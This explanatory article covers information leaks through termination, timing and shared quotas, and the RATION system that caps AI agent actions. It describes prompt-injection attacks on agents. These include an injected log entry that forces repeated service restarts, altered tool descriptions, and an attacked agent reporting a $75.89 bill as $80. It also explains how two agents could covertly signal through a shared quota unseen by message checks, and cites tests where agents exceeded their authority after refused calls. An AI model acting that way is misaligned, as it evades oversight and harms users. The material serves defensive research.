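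Many tools that check programs for leaks deliberately allow those that occur only because a program gets stuck. This standard is called termination-insensitive noninterference. Banning these leaks would require proving that every loop ends or rejecting many useful programs. Researchers often defended the standard by arguing that a program that meets it could leak at most one bit per run.

In 2008, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that this argument fails if the program produces output while it runs. Their example program counts up from zero and publishes each number. When the count reaches the secret number, the program enters an endless loop. If the secret is 5, an observer sees 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then nothing, and so learns the whole secret.

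The tools accept this program because the secret has no influence on the published numbers themselves, only on where they stop. However, the leak is slow. If the secret has N bits and every value is equally likely, an observer who waits for at most t outputs can guess it with a probability of no more than:

(t + 1) / 2ᴺ

For programs that meet the standard, no method does better than this kind of counting. A short secret is still at risk. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so watching up to 100 outputs raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.01% to about 1%. The researchers' program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. They estimated that leaking a credit card number would take 18.5 days and that leaking a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible.

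By the same reasoning, a run limit can cap how much of a secret leaks. If an agent may send at most 20 messages, and only the stopping point depends on the secret, an observer can see 21 outcomes, from no messages to 20. One run can leak at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. Ten runs could leak up to about 44 bits, so the limit has to cover repeated runs as well.

This bound does not account for timing. If an agent takes a minute to read each file in a confidential folder, a reply after 23 minutes suggests that the folder holds about 23 files. According to *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow*, published attacks use timing and termination this way and work in practice.

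An operator could hide the number of files by delivering every reply after exactly one hour. Every user would then wait as long as the slowest permitted run, and a run that hit the limit would still have to return something that looked like a normal answer. This is probably worthwhile only for very sensitive data.

### Quotas that several users share

An outsider can also learn about a run from the resources it leaves for others. Lecture slides by Harvard computer scientist Stephen Chong list resource exhaustion and execution time among the covert channels that Butler Lampson described in 1973. A covert channel is a route that can carry information though it wasn't designed for communication.

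Suppose everyone at a company shares a quota of 100 model calls per minute. An employee's agent makes calls until the provider refuses one. If the refusal comes after 60 calls, other people have used 40 in that minute. By repeating the measurement, the employee may be able to work out when the legal department's agent is busy, without reading any of its data. The measurement also uses up the quota, so the legal department's calls start to fail.

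Two agents could use the quota to communicate on purpose. If one agent either uses it up or leaves it free each minute, the other can read one bit per minute. A four-digit PIN would take 14 minutes to send. Other users' calls would cause errors, but the agents could repeat each bit to correct them. A rule that inspects only messages and files would not detect this.

Separate quotas prevent both the leak and the denial of service, as long as nobody can borrow an unused share. If ten users split 100 calls per minute, each gets ten. But a single active user would also get only ten, and the other 90 would go unused. To reduce this waste, an operator might set separate quotas only for the departments that handle confidential data.

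A refused call can also lead an agent to do something its user never authorised. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 18 web tasks in which the service rejected its requests because of a rate limit. In two of the tasks, the agent acted unsafely while looking for another way to finish, such as by searching more widely on the web or the local machine than the task required. In a related test, where a requested web page didn't exist, the agent acted unsafely in 10 of 12 tasks, mostly by trying other addresses on its own initiative.

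No attacker was involved in these tests. A language model judged which behaviour was unsafe, and two cases out of 18 are too few for a reliable rate. Still, the results suggest that one user's excessive consumption could indirectly cause another user's agent to exceed its authority. An agent should therefore have clear instructions for refused calls, such as to wait or report the failure, and the runtime should enforce the same permissions during recovery as before.

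### Caps as a limit on damage

Run limits can also protect integrity. Suppose a prompt injection takes control of a support agent that can issue refunds. If the runtime allows at most three refunds per run and $200 per refund, the attacker can take no more than $600 in one run. Both limits are needed to cap the loss, because either one alone would leave the number or the size of the refunds unlimited.

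An attacker who can start 50 runs a day could still take $30,000, so the operator also needs a daily limit. This limit has to be high enough to cover legitimate refunds, so the operator can't reduce the possible loss below their total.

A cap works well when harm adds up gradually. An agent limited to ten deletions without approval could have deleted only ten of Yue's emails. But an agent can send a customer database to a stranger in one email, or delete it with one command. Only a cap of zero, which is effectively a ban, would prevent such an action. Operators therefore still need rules about what an agent may send and to whom.

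Many harmless actions can add up to a harmful result. Du and colleagues describe an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart it, and one restart does little harm, but repeated restarts keep the service offline. A limit on the number of restarts would prevent this.

### Risk limits in RATION

RATION applies this idea to whole tasks. Researchers at the search company Perplexity and two universities built it on a 2004 proposal in which an access system adds up the risk of a user's actions and compares the total with a threshold. In practice, RATION keeps a separate count for each quantity and compares each count with its own limit, instead of calculating one overall risk score.

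Before the run starts, a model turns the user's request into limits, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum amount per transfer or a maximum total number of emails. Other limits come from earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. For each category of task, RATION lists the tools those runs used and records how many tool calls, tokens and actions with outside effects they needed. It normally sets each threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of the earlier runs would have exceeded it.

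During the run, ordinary software checks every tool call. It blocks a call that breaks a rule from the request or uses an unlisted tool. When a call exceeds a threshold based on earlier runs, the software only holds it back and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by 50%, and the agent may propose the call again.

These thresholds therefore don't cap a run. A threshold of 10 calls rises to 15 after the first interruption, 22.5 after the second, and about 76 after the fifth. An agent that keeps insisting can continue indefinitely, so the operator still needs a fixed limit on tokens or money.

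The researchers tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks with prompt injections. On DTap, the hardest, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of their tasks under attack (69.1%, up from 65.7%). On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also tested adding the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and on the telecom part of DTap.

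| Controls in use | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Rules from the request about single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also totals from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Also thresholds from earlier runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Most of the protection came from rules about single actions, which resemble ordinary permissions. Totals and thresholds together removed another 17.8 percentage points on AgentDyn but only 2.5 on DTap telecom. These shares depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the controls. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 63.6% to 57.3% when the researchers added the thresholds, but each figure is uncertain by about four points, so the size of the fall is unclear.

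The figures may understate the value of caps, because the tests measure whether an attack reached its goal but not how much damage it did. An attack that steals $200 counts the same as one that steals $20,000. On the other hand, the earlier runs used to set the thresholds came from the same collections of tasks as the tests. Thresholds based on old runs may work less well for a company whose work changes from month to month.

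RATION also stopped all the unsafe behaviour in the tests with refused requests and missing pages. Du and colleagues attribute this to its counts of calls and tokens, which rise above their usual levels when an agent keeps trying alternatives. On the telecom tasks, RATION increased total token use by a third, from 1.63 million to 2.17 million, mainly because a model has to prepare the rules for each task.

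Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could refine their attempts succeeded more often, in up to 15.7% of the telecom tasks. All of their successes in the automated tests relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. In one successful attack, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The agent made the correct call, received the figure $75.89, and told the user $80. This broke no limit because RATION checks the agent's tool calls but not its final answer.
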